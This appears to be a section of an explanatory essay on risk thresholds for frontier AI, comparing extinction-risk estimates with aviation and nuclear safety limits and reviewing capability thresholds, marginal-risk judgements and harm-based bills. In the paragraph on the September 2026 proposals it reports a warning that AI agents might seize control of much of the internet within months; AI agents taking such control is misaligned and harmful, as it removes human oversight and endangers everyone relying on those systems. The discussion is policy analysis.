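Regulators of other dangerous technologies have had to decide how much risk to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

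Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade averages about 1% a year, roughly 100 times the level that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about one in 20,000 a year. That is below the unacceptable level but about 50 times the broadly acceptable one, so even on this estimate a nuclear operator would have to keep reducing the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all these figures, but say that if any deserve weight, the superforecasters' do.

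Price reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with aviation. He estimates one serious accident per ten million commercial flights and suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. His comparison leaves out the benefits, which might justify a higher limit, and the number of people at risk, which might justify a far lower one. The larger difficulty is measuring the risk. Engineers can test engines and valves, record how often they fail, and combine the results into a figure for the whole aircraft, but no ASI developer could show that its system met a government limit of, say, one in a million.

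### How AI companies and governments set limits now

Companies that develop the most advanced AI mostly set capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as levels of ability that trigger particular safety measures. For example, a company might test whether a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and strengthen its security if it can. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and that Google said its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks.

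The great advantage of these thresholds is that people can test for them, which they can't do with a probability of extinction. But neither a threshold nor a rating such as "low risk" specifies how much danger remains once the safety measures are in place. Newman and colleagues object that companies have largely set the thresholds themselves, although the risks fall on everyone. An opinion article in The Business Times, *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, says nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased.

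Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers use different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare. The method can also hide a growing danger. If ten companies release models in turn, and each model adds one percentage point to the risk posed by the previous one, every release looks minor but the total risk rises by ten points.

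A draft bill that Anthropic supports would set limits by the size of the harm. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a hostile opinion piece, the bill would have regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal, so the piece is unfair to conclude that AI would be allowed to kill up to 50 people. But a limit on harm alone is incomplete, because almost any powerful technology has some chance of killing 50 people. Regulators would also need to know how likely the harm has to be before they block a model. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000.

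The proposals of September 2026 to slow AI development were also based on capabilities. In an essay published on 12 September, after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Homeland Security News Wire reports his concern that large numbers of AI agents might seize control of much of the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months. This warning has no probability attached. In another essay, Amodei had argued for government action because the model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI posed real risks to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow. The Business Times says that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his call to pace development, which did not require them to agree on a p(doom).

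None of these thresholds or proposals is based on a stated probability that a superintelligence would disregard human rights. Hubinger's and Hinton's figures helped put the subject in the news, but the main argument for action has been that AI is becoming dangerous faster than people are learning to control it. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, calls the resulting problem an evidence dilemma, because if governments act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late.

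Bengio gave Canadian members of parliament similar advice, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He told them that nobody can predict the future and that AI researchers disagree about which scenarios to expect, which range from fantastically good to terrible. He said governments should therefore invest in seeing "through this fog better" and make sure they avoid the catastrophic cases. Investing in better information makes sense at almost any estimate of the risk, but how much to give up to avoid the catastrophic cases still depends on how likely they are.
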